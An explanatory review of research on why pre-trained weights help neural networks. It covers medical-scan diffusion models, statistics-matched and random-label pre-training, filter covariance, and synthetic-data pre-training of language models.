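Most research on transfer concerns networks that recognise what is in an image. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026), Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk asked whether weights learned on photographs also help a network that generates CT and MR scans, and which property of the weights matters. The weights learned on photographs gave better images than random weights in every direct comparison. Random weights with the same statistics as the learned weights gave much worse images than ordinary random weights.

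### From noise to an image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, the experimenter mixes a real image x with random noise ε,

z = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network learns to recover the image from the mixture. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, introduced JiT, a vision transformer that does this directly on pixels. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise, runs the network to get a prediction of the clean image, moves a little way towards that prediction, and repeats. A step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.6 covers a fifth of the remaining distance. A latent diffusion model works in the same way on a compressed version of the image. A separately trained autoencoder does the compressing and later turns the result back into pixels.

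The main score is FID, which here measures how far generated scans are from real ones, so lower is better. Matsoukas and colleagues used it to measure how far medical datasets are from ImageNet.

FID relies on features learned from photographs, which might be a poor guide to the quality of medical images. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, tested this with 16 generators and four kinds of scan. Rankings based on ImageNet features matched those of medical experts more closely than rankings based on RadImageNet features did. On chest X-rays, the ImageNet scores put the generators in the same order as the radiologists did. But across all 16 generators, even the most promising ImageNet score had a correlation of only 0.475 with the experts' ratings (p = 0.064). Large differences in FID are therefore more trustworthy than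 small ones.

### What the photograph weights add

Georgiou and colleagues trained a network on about 515,000 CT and MR slices from RadImageNet. They compared starting from random weights with starting from the weights of the same network already trained to generate ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Weights (millions) | FID, random | FID, photograph weights | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 131 | 55.50 | 36.48 | 34% |
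| JiT-L | 459 | 41.27 | 32.34 | 22% |
| JiT-H | 952 | 47.89 | 32.83 | 31% |
| Latent model | 675 | 19.05 | 16.43 | 14% |

Repeated runs from random weights differed by at most 2.0 points for JiT-B and 0.4 for the latent model, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. Pre-training on photographs also helped on BraTS, a collection of brain tumour MR scans, where it lowered the FID of JiT-L from 37.93 to 29.34 and that of the latent model from 9.22 to 7.66.

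The latent model probably gains less because its autoencoder was already trained on photographs. Even the "random" version uses that autoencoder, so the comparison measures only what the pre-trained denoising network adds.

Some of the gain may come from faster learning. The JiT networks trained for about 143,000 steps on the scans, whereas Li and He trained theirs for roughly 250,000 to 750,000 steps on ImageNet. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that object detectors trained from scratch caught up with pre-trained ones when they trained for longer. Georgiou and colleagues did not report longer runs, so their results don't show whether the generators would catch up too.

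Pre-training on medical images worked less well than pre-training on photographs. JiT-B reached an FID of 36.73 on BraTS after pre-training on RadImageNet, compared with 31.73 after pre-training on ImageNet. This agrees with most comparisons of natural and medical images as pre-training data for classifiers. But ImageNet has more than twice as many images as the RadImageNet subset, so the two sources differed in size as well as in the type of image.

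### Matched statistics do worse than random weights

Georgiou and colleagues applied the statistics-matched control separately to each tensor (an array of weights), then trained the model for 80 epochs, as they did from the other starting points.

| Network | FID, random | FID, matched statistics | FID, photograph weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L | 41.27 | 62.64 | 32.34 |
| Latent model | 19.05 | 51.45 | 16.43 |

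In the 2022 comparison of classifiers, matched statistics also sometimes did worse than random weights, but mostly by small margins. Here they raised the latent model's FID by 32 points. Georgiou and colleagues conclude that the benefit of pre-training comes from the specific weight values, not their distribution. They don't explain why matched statistics did so much harm, so the explanations below are inferences from how these networks are built and trained.

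One likely cause is that some layers normally start at zero. Each block of a diffusion transformer adds its result to its input, after multiplying the result by a set of learned gates:

output = input + gate · f(input)

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) starts all the gates and the final layer at zero. With its gates at zero, each block initially passes its input on unchanged. JiT uses the same kind of block, and *Joint inference of weak lensing convergence map and cosmology with diffusion models* (2026) cites both designs as precedents for this initialization. Training moves these weights away from zero, so a statistics-matched network starts with random values instead of zeros. All 24 blocks of JiT-L would then add noise to the signal from the first step.

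The matching may also give the gates the wrong size. In Peebles and Xie's design, the layer that computes the gates also computes the other adjustments a block makes for the noise level and the class label. If the matching uses one mean and one variance for that whole layer, the redrawn gates will be about as large as the other adjustments, even if the trained gates were much smaller.

Peebles and Xie compared their design with a similar block that has no gates. After 400,000 steps, the FID on ImageNet was 19.47 with gates that started at zero and 25.21 without gates. That difference of about 6 points is far smaller than the 32 points the latent model lost, so losing the zero start may not fully explain the latent model's result. Random values as large as those in a trained network could do more harm than ordinary small ones, but nobody has measured this.

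Another possible cause is the size of the other weights. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that weights grow as a diffusion model trains, so each update changes them proportionally less. The statistics-matched network would then start with the large, slow-moving weights of a trained network but none of its features. A higher learning rate might help, as might leaving the gates and the final layer at zero while matching everything else, but Georgiou and colleagues don't report testing either.

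The control rules out the narrowest version of the initialisation account for these two networks, because matching the scale of each tensor reproduced none of the benefit. But it can't measure how much the features contribute, because most of the gap between matched and photograph weights comes from the matched weights doing worse than ordinary random weights. The gap is 30 points for JiT-L and 35 for the latent model, while the photograph weights improve on ordinary random weights by only 9 and 3 points.

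### Disease labels and spatial organisation

To find out what the arrangement of the weights might provide, Georgiou and colleagues first tested whether pre-training helps the network represent what a scan shows. They froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to its activations. The probe had to tell apart 19 classes of disease or injury, although the networks had been trained with only five labels, all for body regions.

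The probe's accuracy did not predict image quality. Its accuracy was about 56% for JiT-B with either starting point, although the FIDs were 55.50 and 36.48. In the latent model, random weights gave a more accurate probe than photograph weights (55.7% versus 51.0%) but worse images.

They then measured how the activations were organised across the image. The measure compares the activations for pairs of image patches:

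LDS = average similarity of nearby patches − average similarity of distant patches

If neighbouring patches have an average similarity of 0.5 and distant ones 0.1, the score is 0.4. A high score means the network represents nearby patches, such as two from the same organ, much more similarly than distant ones.

The idea came from *What matters for Representation Alignment?* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025), which studied a method that speeds up the training of an image generator by making its activations imitate those of a pre-trained encoder. Across 27 encoders, the generator's FID had an absolute correlation of 0.85 with the encoder's LDS, but only 0.26 with the encoder's ImageNet accuracy. Mixing a summary of the whole image into each patch raised the encoder's accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5% but worsened the generator's FID from 19.2 to 25.4.

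Georgiou and colleagues applied the measure to the generators themselves. The original version gave inconclusive results, so they subtracted the average activation of each image's patches and left out the first and last blocks. The highest score among the remaining blocks then had a correlation of 0.85 with FID across 12 JiT models. On the fitted line, a score 0.01 higher corresponds to an FID about 3 points lower. From the difference in scores between pre-trained and randomly initialised networks, the line predicts 92% of the improvement in FID for JiT-B, 58% for JiT-L and 52% for JiT-H, or about two thirds on average. The average stayed about the same when they left out both models of a given size before fitting the line.

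With only twelve models, a correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.96, even if the models were independent. They are not independent, because several are the same architecture trained on different amounts of data. The researchers also adjusted the measure after the first version failed, although leaving out more blocks at each end raised the correlation further, to as much as 0.95.

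The correlation doesn't show that spatial organisation causes better images, since anything that makes training go well could improve both. Singh and colleagues have better evidence of a causal role in their own setting. When they changed the method to pass on more of the encoder's spatial structure, the generators learned faster. Imitating SIFT and HOG, two older kinds of hand-designed image features, also helped somewhat. Similarly, synthetic Gabor filters sped up the training of medical classifiers in 2019.

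Good spatial organisation is compatible with both explanations of pre-training. The network may have kept the organisation it learned from photographs, as the feature reuse hypothesis predicts, or it may have started from a point that made such organisation easier to learn from the scans. Georgiou and colleagues measured the score after training on scans, so the score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

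Some evidence suggests that the same features can serve both scans and photographs. When Georgiou and colleagues trained one JiT-L on both together, its activations for the two stayed similar through the first 17 of its 24 blocks and then diverged. Adding photographs to the fine-tuning data also lowered the FID on scans slightly, from 32.34 to 30.94 at best.

### Putting single blocks back

The researchers also measured how much each block's weights changed during fine-tuning, using the root-mean-square change, which does not shrink merely because a block has more weights. The weights changed less in early blocks than in later ones, and less in larger networks than in smaller ones.

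They then took a fully fine-tuned JiT-L and reset one block at a time to the weights it had after pre-training on photographs. Zhang and colleagues had done the same with random starting weights. A reset block might output signals of the wrong size, so they repeated the test after rescaling its output.

| Block returned to photograph weights | Rise in FID | Rise in FID after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
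| 1st | 167.4 | 101.0 |
| 2nd | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| 21st | 33.8 | 14.3 |
| 24th | 48.5 | 19.0 |

Reverting the first block to the weights it had learned from photographs did by far the most damage, although that block had changed less than the deeper ones. Several middle blocks had changed more, but reverting them did much less damage.

The first block's weights moved only a small distance during fine-tuning, but its original version no longer worked in the finished network. This undermines arguments that infer feature reuse from small changes in the weights. A small change in the first block alters the input to all 23 later blocks, which have adapted to the new version. The first block's photograph features may still have been very useful when fine-tuning began, since this test shows only whether they fit the network at the end.

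The middle blocks are weaker evidence of reuse than they seem. Zhang and colleagues found that giving many ResNet blocks fresh random weights did little harm, probably because most of the signal bypasses each block through the connection that adds its input to its output. JiT blocks also have these connections, so random weights might do little harm in the middle ones too.

### How much medical data the weights replace

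JiT-B reached a better FID when it was pre-trained and then fine-tuned on a quarter of the scans (42.5) than when it was trained from random weights on all of them (55.5). The advantage of pre-training shrank from 30 points with a quarter of the data to 19 with all of it, but remained large.

However, every network trained for 80 epochs, so those trained on a quarter of the scans took only a quarter as many steps, about 36,000 instead of 143,000. Georgiou and colleagues note that the randomly initialised network failed to converge when trained on the smallest set. More steps on the same scans might have narrowed the gap.

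They estimate that training from scratch would need about ten times as much data to match pre-training, and call the figure illustrative. They assume that the randomly initialised network would improve at its present rate until it reached 42.5, then at the pre-trained network's slower rate. Without that slowdown, the same curves give a factor of about four. Each curve is based on three dataset sizes, and more scans of the same body regions might not provide the variety that ImageNet does.

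A better FID also doesn't necessarily make the images more useful to doctors. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) found that ranking methods for generating kidney tumours by FID gave a different order from ranking them by how much their images helped train a network to outline tumours. Georgiou and colleagues therefore added two checks, using 100,000 generated images from each version of JiT-B. The first compared generated images with real scans on 93 measurements that radiology researchers use to describe scans. The distance between them fell from 87.46 with random weights to 37.99 with photograph weights.

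The second check was to train a ResNet-50 on the generated images to recognise the 19 classes of disease or injury in real scans. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.43 with images from the randomly initialised generator and 0.47 with images from the pre-trained one. A classifier trained on real scans reached 0.72. No clinicians assessed the generated images. Both datasets consist of two-dimensional slices of CT or MR scans.

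## Pre-training on random labels

The experiments with image generators suggest that the benefit of pre-training depends on how the weights are arranged. That arrangement could be a full set of edge detectors, or only a tendency for neighbouring weights in a filter to be similar. Pre-training a network on images with random labels is one way to narrow this down. The network can memorise each image's label, but there are no classes to learn, so it can't carry over knowledge of objects.

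*Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues, 2018) tried this on video clips of human actions. The network reached 35.0% accuracy from scratch, 40.2% after pre-training on other clips with random labels, and 69.8% after pre-training with correct labels. Most of the benefit required correct labels, although pre-training with them also used more clips.

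They did not check whether pre-training on random labels had merely changed the size of the weights. A classifier's weights tend to grow during training, because larger outputs reduce the usual loss once the answers are right. In a network without normalisation, larger weights in one layer also produce larger gradients in the others, which can speed up later training.

### Faster and slower training with VGG16

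Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added a control for scale in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). They pre-trained VGG16 for 120 epochs on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, giving each image one of five labels at random. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the network on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images, with either real labels or ten new random ones. In both cases, the pre-trained network fitted the training images faster than a network trained from scratch with the same settings, but with real labels its final test accuracy was lower.

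Before fine-tuning, they multiplied the weights in each layer by a constant to restore the layer's original norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Mean Var does the reverse, keeping the scale and destroying the arrangement. The speed-up remained, so scale alone cannot explain it. In a smaller network, training was even faster without this step, so scale does contribute when it isn't corrected.

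The rescaling control does not cover ResNet18, because Maennel and colleagues saw no obvious way to rescale it without changing its predictions. In their two main sets of ImageNet experiments, ResNet18 always trained faster after pre-training on random labels, but in one set none of the rescaled architectures did. The best evidence for a benefit beyond scale therefore comes from VGG16 and smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

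The same procedure can also slow training. With 50 random classes, slightly larger starting weights and 80 epochs of pre-training, VGG16 learned more slowly than when it was trained from scratch, on both real and random labels. Because several settings changed at once, the comparison does not show which one caused the slowdown.

Maennel and colleagues traced the slowdown to the upper layers. During pre-training, many units there came to respond to only a few images, and when fine-tuning began, many responded to almost none. A rectified unit that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient, so it stops learning and the network loses capacity. Wider layers leave more working units. In a small network with the same slowdown, widening the last hidden layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the problem.

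### Why the weights align with the data

To explain the speed-up, Maennel and colleagues studied the covariance of the first-layer weights. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, one for each number in the image patch it is applied to. The covariance matrix of the patches, Σₓ, records how each pair of these numbers varies together. Its eigenvectors are directions along which the patches vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the direction with the most variance is close to overall brightness. In 5 × 5 patches from CIFAR-10, the variance was 12.3 along the first direction and 1.45 along the second.

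The filters have a covariance matrix of their own, Σw = E[wwᵀ], where w is the list of weights in one filter. Maennel and colleagues proved that after training on random labels, Σw has the same eigenvectors as Σₓ, provided that the eigenvalues of Σₓ all differ. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The patches are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The starting weights have no preferred direction, as with independent normal draws.
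- The labels are independent of the images.

The result holds after any number of training steps, whatever the later layers look like.

The proof relies on symmetry. The first layer uses a patch x only through the product w·x. If G is a rotation or reflection, then (Gw)·(Gx) = w·x, so applying G to both the first-layer weights and the patches leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The updates to those weights are also transformed by G. If G leaves the distribution of patches unchanged, the transformed training run is exactly as likely as the original, so G also leaves the distribution of the trained weights unchanged.

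For a two-dimensional example, take a filter with one weight for each of two neighbouring pixels. Each pixel has variance 2.5, and the covariance between them is 1.5. With a semicolon separating the rows of a matrix,

Σₓ = [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5]

The eigenvectors are (1, 1), the pixels' shared brightness, with variance 4, and (1, −1), the difference between them, with variance 1. Swapping the pixels leaves their distribution unchanged, so swapping the two weights must leave the weights' distribution unchanged too. Both weights therefore have the same variance p, and

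Σw = [p, q; q, p]

where q is their covariance. Every matrix of this form has the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whatever the values of p and q.

### How training divides the variance

Symmetry does not determine p and q. Even untrained weights satisfy the theorem, because independent weights with equal variance have q = 0 and vary equally in every direction. What matters for later training is how the variance of the weights is divided among the directions. Maennel and colleagues describe this with a function f, which maps the standard deviation σᵢ of the data along eigenvector vᵢ to the standard deviation τᵢ of the weights along it:

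τᵢ = f(σᵢ) = √(vᵢᵀ Σw vᵢ)

Suppose that after training the weights have variance 3 in the brightness direction and 1 in the difference direction. Then f(2) = √3 ≈ 1.73 and f(1) = 1. In terms of the two weights, p is 2 and q is 1. A Mean Var redraw would keep p at 2 but set q to 0, so the weights would have variance 2 in both directions.

The variance of the unit's output before the rectifier is the weight variance times the data variance, summed over the directions. This is 3 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 13 for the trained weights and 2 · 4 + 2 · 1 = 10 for the redrawn ones. The individual weights have the same scale in both cases, but the trained filters respond more strongly to the directions in which the images vary most.

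In the experiments, f usually rose and then fell, though sometimes it only rose or only fell. Maennel and colleagues suggest that directions with more variance in the data produce larger updates, which make the weights grow. If a few directions began to dominate the layer's output, training might then compensate by limiting them. The paper proves neither effect.

Real patches overlap and are not normally distributed, so the alignment is only approximate, but the filters' covariance still matched the eigenvectors of CIFAR-10 patches far better than it matched random axes. The same was true with real labels, probably because a patch of a few pixels contains little information about the class.

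### Drawing filters from the learned covariance

If the benefit comes from the filters' covariance, new filters drawn with the same covariance should work as well as the learned ones. Maennel and colleagues tested this in a network with one convolutional layer of 64 filters. They pre-trained it on 10,000 images with random labels, then replaced every filter with a random draw from a normal distribution with the learned covariance, so none of the individual learned filters remained. The network still trained as fast as one that kept its pre-trained filters, to within measurement error, on both real and random labels. In this small network, matching the covariance recovered essentially all of the benefit that remained after rescaling.

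For a network with three convolutional layers, they computed the filters instead of pre-training them. Each layer's filters were the 16 directions of greatest variance in its input, with strengths chosen by hand. The table gives accuracy on real CIFAR-10 labels.

| Starting point of the three layers | Training, 100 steps | Test, 100 steps | Training, 1,000 steps | Test, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
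| Random | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| Computed from the images | 41% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 41% | 39% | 78% | 57% |

Maennel and colleagues conclude that the computed filters match pre-training, which is true after 100 steps and, on test images, also after 1,000. But after 1,000 steps the computed filters had added only 10 points to training accuracy, compared with 20 for pre-training, so the network had learned something else during pre-training that helped it fit the data. The choice of directions also mattered a great deal. With the 16 directions of least variance, training accuracy after 100 steps was 15%, half that with random weights.

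Covariance also accounts for much of what filters learn from real labels. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* tests this on a ConvMixer, a convolutional network in which each filter processes a single channel. With the filters frozen and the other weights trained on ImageNet for ten epochs, accuracy was 47.4% with ordinary random filters, 53.4% with filters drawn from the covariance of trained ones, and 54.4% with the exact trained filters. When the filters were trained too, all three versions scored between 54.5% and 55.5%.

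*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) extends the idea to whole networks. At the largest width tested, a network with the weights of every layer sampled using the trained network's covariances reached 85% accuracy without further training, compared with 92% for the trained network. Retraining only the classifier raised this to 89%. Harder tasks might require wider networks, since individual units in networks trained on ImageNet sometimes have specialised roles.

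### Between scale and features

The covariance matrix of a filter's 27 weights has 378 distinct entries, compared with the two numbers Mean Var keeps for the same layer and the 1,728 weights in its 64 learned filters. Covariance therefore preserves much more than scale, but it describes only which combinations of pixels the filters respond to most strongly as a group, so no single filter has to be a recognisable edge detector. It is also a candidate for the "low-level statistics" that Neyshabur and colleagues credited with part of the benefit of pre-training.

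This falls between reused features and a good starting point. The covariance comes from the source images, as a feature does, but researchers can compute a useful version of it without training a network. A Mean Var redraw destroys the covariance, which may also account for some of the gap between matched statistics and weight transfer.

A newer experiment confirms that scale and covariance both contribute but are not the whole explanation. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a network with six convolutional layers to memorise one set of random labels for CIFAR-10 and then another. After about the first five epochs, each epoch of pre-training shortened fine-tuning by about one epoch. During pre-training, the norm of the output layer grew 24-fold, while that of the convolutional layers grew by only 14%.

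They then reset all the weights except those of one type. Keeping only the output layer preserved a substantial speed-up, but it disappeared when they restored the layer's original norm. The speed-up from keeping only the convolutional layers remained after rescaling. Keeping just the covariance of the convolutional weights preserved part of the benefit, but pre-training for more than about ten epochs did not increase it.

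Two of Yu and Guth's other results are harder to explain by alignment. Pre-training on images of random pixels also helped, and for some lengths of pre-training it saved more epochs than it took. Such images vary equally in every direction, so first-layer filters cannot learn the covariance of photographs from them. Pre-training no longer helped when the researchers drew new random labels for the CIFAR-10 images after every epoch. The symmetry argument also applies to changing labels, so sharing eigenvectors with the data is not enough to speed up training.

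In some tasks, pre-training on random labels may help mainly by changing the scale of the weights. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on lists of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, where the correct label was the product of six of them. Training first on a small set of random labels made the output layer grow relative to the input layer, and the networks then learned the real task faster. The inputs vary equally in every direction, apart from chance differences in a small sample, so the weights had little to align with.

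### From text to images

In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) used random labels to adapt language models to vision. They took GPT-2, a transformer with 355 million weights trained on text, and added a new, randomly initialised layer that turns image patches into inputs. They trained the whole network on random labels for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and then fitted a linear classifier to its activations on other images.

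| Preparation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No training on random labels | 62.7% | 35.0% |
| Random labels, starting from random weights | 74.2% | 49.1% |
| Random labels, starting from GPT-2 weights | 82.3% | 56.3% |

On CIFAR-10, training on random labels added 11.5 points, and starting from the text-trained weights added another 8.1. GPT-2 weights also helped a little with training on real labels, raising test accuracy from 86.0% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.5% to 68.8% on ImageNet. When Luo and Shen copied the GPT-2 weights into the transformer layers of an object detector, its AP on COCO rose from 36.2 to 38.3.

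They use the covariance theorem to explain the adaptation, but its assumptions hold only for the new patch layer. The GPT-2 weights are in the blocks above, and training on text has given them a preferred direction. Alignment might therefore explain part of the 11.5 points, but the theorem doesn't explain the further 8.1 points.

The scale of the weights might explain some of that gain. Luo and Shen found many more extreme weights in GPT-2 than in the same architecture trained on images, but they did not test rescaled or statistics-matched versions. Their randomly initialised baseline also trained poorly, even though much smaller networks can memorise random labels completely. It fitted only 34.2% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% for the network that started from GPT-2.

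The benefit may not be specific to language either. Chronos-T5, which was pre-trained on time series, reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with real labels, slightly more than GPT-2. On CIFAR-100 it reached 58.1%, compared with 60.4% for GPT-2. The two models have different architectures, so the comparison is rough.

Luo and Shen also trained only the first five of GPT-2's 24 blocks on real labels and froze the rest. The network reached 85.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 87.1% it reached when all blocks were trained. The frozen blocks kept weights learned only from text, but it is unclear how much those weights contributed without a comparison to frozen random blocks.

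## Text models pre-trained on meaningless sequences

A network that trains on random labels still sees real images, so it can learn the covariance of their pixels. Text models allow a more extreme test, in which a short program generates pre-training sequences from arbitrary symbols, with no words, grammar or facts. If pre-training on them helps with real text, the model must be carrying over either a general operation, such as copying a symbol or finding where it last appeared, or a property of the weights, such as their scale. Such an operation would be a reused feature, like an edge detector in an image classifier.

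Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, found that scale accounts for a good part of the benefit of pre-training, but Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, concluded that scale cannot explain the benefit.

### Removing repeated symbols

Wu and colleagues used T5-Small, a transformer with 60 million weights that reads one sequence and writes another. They pre-trained it on several synthetic tasks:

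- LIME involves a rule such as A + B = C, a list of substitutions for its letters, and the result of making them. The model sees two of the three and has to produce the third.
- In Set, the model rewrites a sequence without its repeated symbols, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b".
- In Identity, the model copies the sequence.

They then fine-tuned the model on six real tasks: summarising news articles, turning requests into formal queries (two tasks, MTOP and WebQSP), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), translating Java code into C#, and working out which chemicals could produce a given molecule (retrosynthesis).

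The published T5-Small, which had trained on web text for 524,000 steps, served as the upper reference point. The share of its benefit that another starting point recovers is

share = (score − random score) / (T5 score − random score)

On summarisation, the model scored 18.9 when trained from random weights, 33.2 after pre-training on LIME and 35.8 after normal pre-training. LIME therefore gave (33.2 − 18.9) / (35.8 − 18.9), or 85%, of the improvement that normal pre-training gave.

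| Starting point | Pre-training steps | Average share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 10,000 | 77% |
| LIME | 30,000 | 67% |
| Set | 10,000 | 65% |
| Identity | 5,000 | 46% |
| Random weights with the statistics of the Set model | none | 39% |
| Random weights with one layer-norm value lowered | none | 21% |

Pre-training on Wikipedia text recovered more of the benefit than either Set or LIME, with the same number of steps as Set and a third as many as LIME. Its largest lead over LIME was on SQuAD, where it reached 67.1% exact answers, compared with 50.4% for LIME. Wu and colleagues conclude that synthetic tasks showed no advantage in efficiency, although earlier work had suggested one.

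The averages also give equal weight to tasks on which pre-training helps little. On code translation, a model trained from random weights scored 57.0 and the published model 61.6, so one point is more than a fifth of the benefit. LIME's share of the benefit on this task was 43% in the main results but 19% when averaged over five runs.

As with images, pre-training helped less when there were more examples of the target task. With 1,000 articles to learn from, summarisation scores were 12.2 from random weights, 28.4 after LIME and 29.6 after normal pre-training. With 100,000 articles, they were 35.1, 37.6 and 39.1.

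### Scale and a single layer-norm value

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of scale alone by initialising a model so that the statistics of each weight tensor matched those of a synthetically pre-trained model. The table compares this initialisation with the exact Set weights, and most of the figures are averages over five runs.

| Target task | Random | Statistics of Set | Exact Set weights | Published T5 |
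|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 18.9 | 29.4 | 32.8 | 35.8 |
| MTOP | 38.6 | 67.3 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| WebQSP | 25.8 | 63.0 | 73.6 | 82.3 |
| SQuAD | 16.0 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 77.4 |
| Java to C# | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| Retrosynthesis | 39.0 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 43.5 |

On the first three tasks, the statistics alone provided over 60% of the benefit of normal pre-training and at least three quarters of the benefit of Set. On SQuAD, they provided about a quarter of the benefit of normal pre-training, though the score varied by 6.5 points between runs. They added little or nothing on the last two tasks, where the random network scored close to the pre-trained one.

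Matching only the scale of each tensor worked about as well as matching both its scale and its mean. Using one standard deviation for the whole model, plus one value for all the layer norms, was much less reliable. With values taken from the LIME model, the summarisation score fell to 15.5, below the score from ordinary random weights. The relative scale of the weights in different parts of the network therefore mattered more than their overall scale.

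The layer norms mattered especially. A layer norm rescales the numbers that represent each token to a standard size, then multiplies them by learned values, which start at 1 in T5. In most layers of the synthetically pre-trained models, the learned values in the layer norm just before attention averaged below 0.4. When Wu and colleagues set all of these values to 0.2 and left everything else random, the summarisation score rose from 18.9 to 28.2 and the MTOP score from 38.6 to 56.4, about half the benefit of normal pre-training on each.

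This is probably because a lower value makes attention less selective at the start of training. In self-attention, the query and the key are each proportional to the layer-norm value g, so their match score is proportional to g². Lowering g from 1 to 0.2 makes every score 25 times smaller. Suppose a token's match scores with two others are 5 and 0. The softmax then gives them weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the second token is almost ignored. Dividing the scores by 25 gives 0.2 and 0, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and training can still easily adjust which token matters.

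This result favours the narrowest version of the initialisation account, since a single number contains no learned operation. It also suggests that the default initialisation suited small datasets badly. Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate for each task by trying three values on the randomly initialised model, which is fairer to the baseline than the approach in most of the medical studies. But on the four tasks where the statistics helped most (summarisation, MTOP, WebQSP and SQuAD), the best rate was the lowest of the three, so a lower one might have worked better.

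### A short first stage before real text

Jiang and colleagues used synthetic sequences as a first stage before ordinary pre-training. They trained GPT-2-style transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it, on tasks such as Set, sorting, and merging two sequences without repeats. They then gave each model new random token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) and trained it on text, code or mathematics. The table shows how much of the original data the model needed to match the loss of a model that skipped the first stage.

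| Target data | Tokens in the original data | Synthetic tokens | Original data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

The synthetic tokens amounted to about 0.3% of the original text data and 0.2% of the code. For mathematics, 0.1% was enough to improve the model, but achieving the saving shown in the table required about 0.6%. In a larger model with 1.3 billion weights, 82 million synthetic tokens reduced the data needed to 66% of the original amount for text and 75% for code.

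These models trained on relatively little data for their size. The web-text model trained on about five tokens per weight, while a common rule for efficient use of computation is about 20. Some of the saving might therefore disappear with longer training.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained for longer and still found a benefit. Their synthetic data consist of grids of cells that change step by step. A small random neural network sets the rule for how each cell responds to its neighbours, and every sequence has a new rule, which the model has to work out from the earlier grids. After this first stage, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 98 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity was about 6% lower than without the first stage. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

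In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the grids even beat text as a first stage. A model that started with 164 million grid tokens ended with 5% lower perplexity than one that started with 1.6 billion tokens of text. The comparison differs from the Wikipedia one, so the two results need not contradict each other. Wu and colleagues gave the model no other pre-training, so text had the advantage of teaching it about language. Lee and colleagues went on to train all their models on billions of tokens of text, so starting with text taught them little that they would not have learned anyway.

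### Shuffling the weights

To find out whether scale explains the benefit, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer before fine-tuning, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. In a separate test, they added random noise to the weights. They ran both tests on very small transformers, with two layers and 16 numbers per token, and used four artificial target tasks:

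- In the lookup task, the model sees 30 pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and has to give its value.
- In addition, it adds two five-digit numbers.
- In reversed addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers written backwards, so that it can carry digits in the order in which it writes them.
- In sorting, it puts ten numbers in order.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same tests in a short paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, along with a fifth target task that uses real English. In that task, a slightly wider model predicts the last token of a passage from a simple story. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

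| Target task | Pre-trained | Shuffled | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.10 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 98.9 | 17.2 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 11.3 |
| Addition | 87.8 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 56.4 | 59.1 |
| Reversed addition | 90.1 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 83.6 | 76.4 |
| Sorting | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 | 82.7 |
| Stories | 41.6 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

Shuffling the weights removed 93% of the gain on lookup and addition, so the scale of the weights explains almost none of it. But on sorting, the shuffled weights kept about 70% of the gain. They also kept about 64% on the stories, although that gain was only 1.4 points and results varied by up to 0.4 points between runs. The reversed addition result is hard to interpret because the accuracy from random weights varied by 23 points.

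The noise test is less informative than shuffling because the noise did harm beyond removing what the model had learned. With the larger amount of noise, accuracy on sorting fell to less than half the accuracy with random weights.

In another control, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols in the training sequences instead of the weights. Pre-training on these sequences brought no overall benefit, so training for a while on the same symbols isn't enough. The benefit of normal pre-training could still come from the scale of the weights, because a model with less structure to learn may also end up with weights of different sizes.

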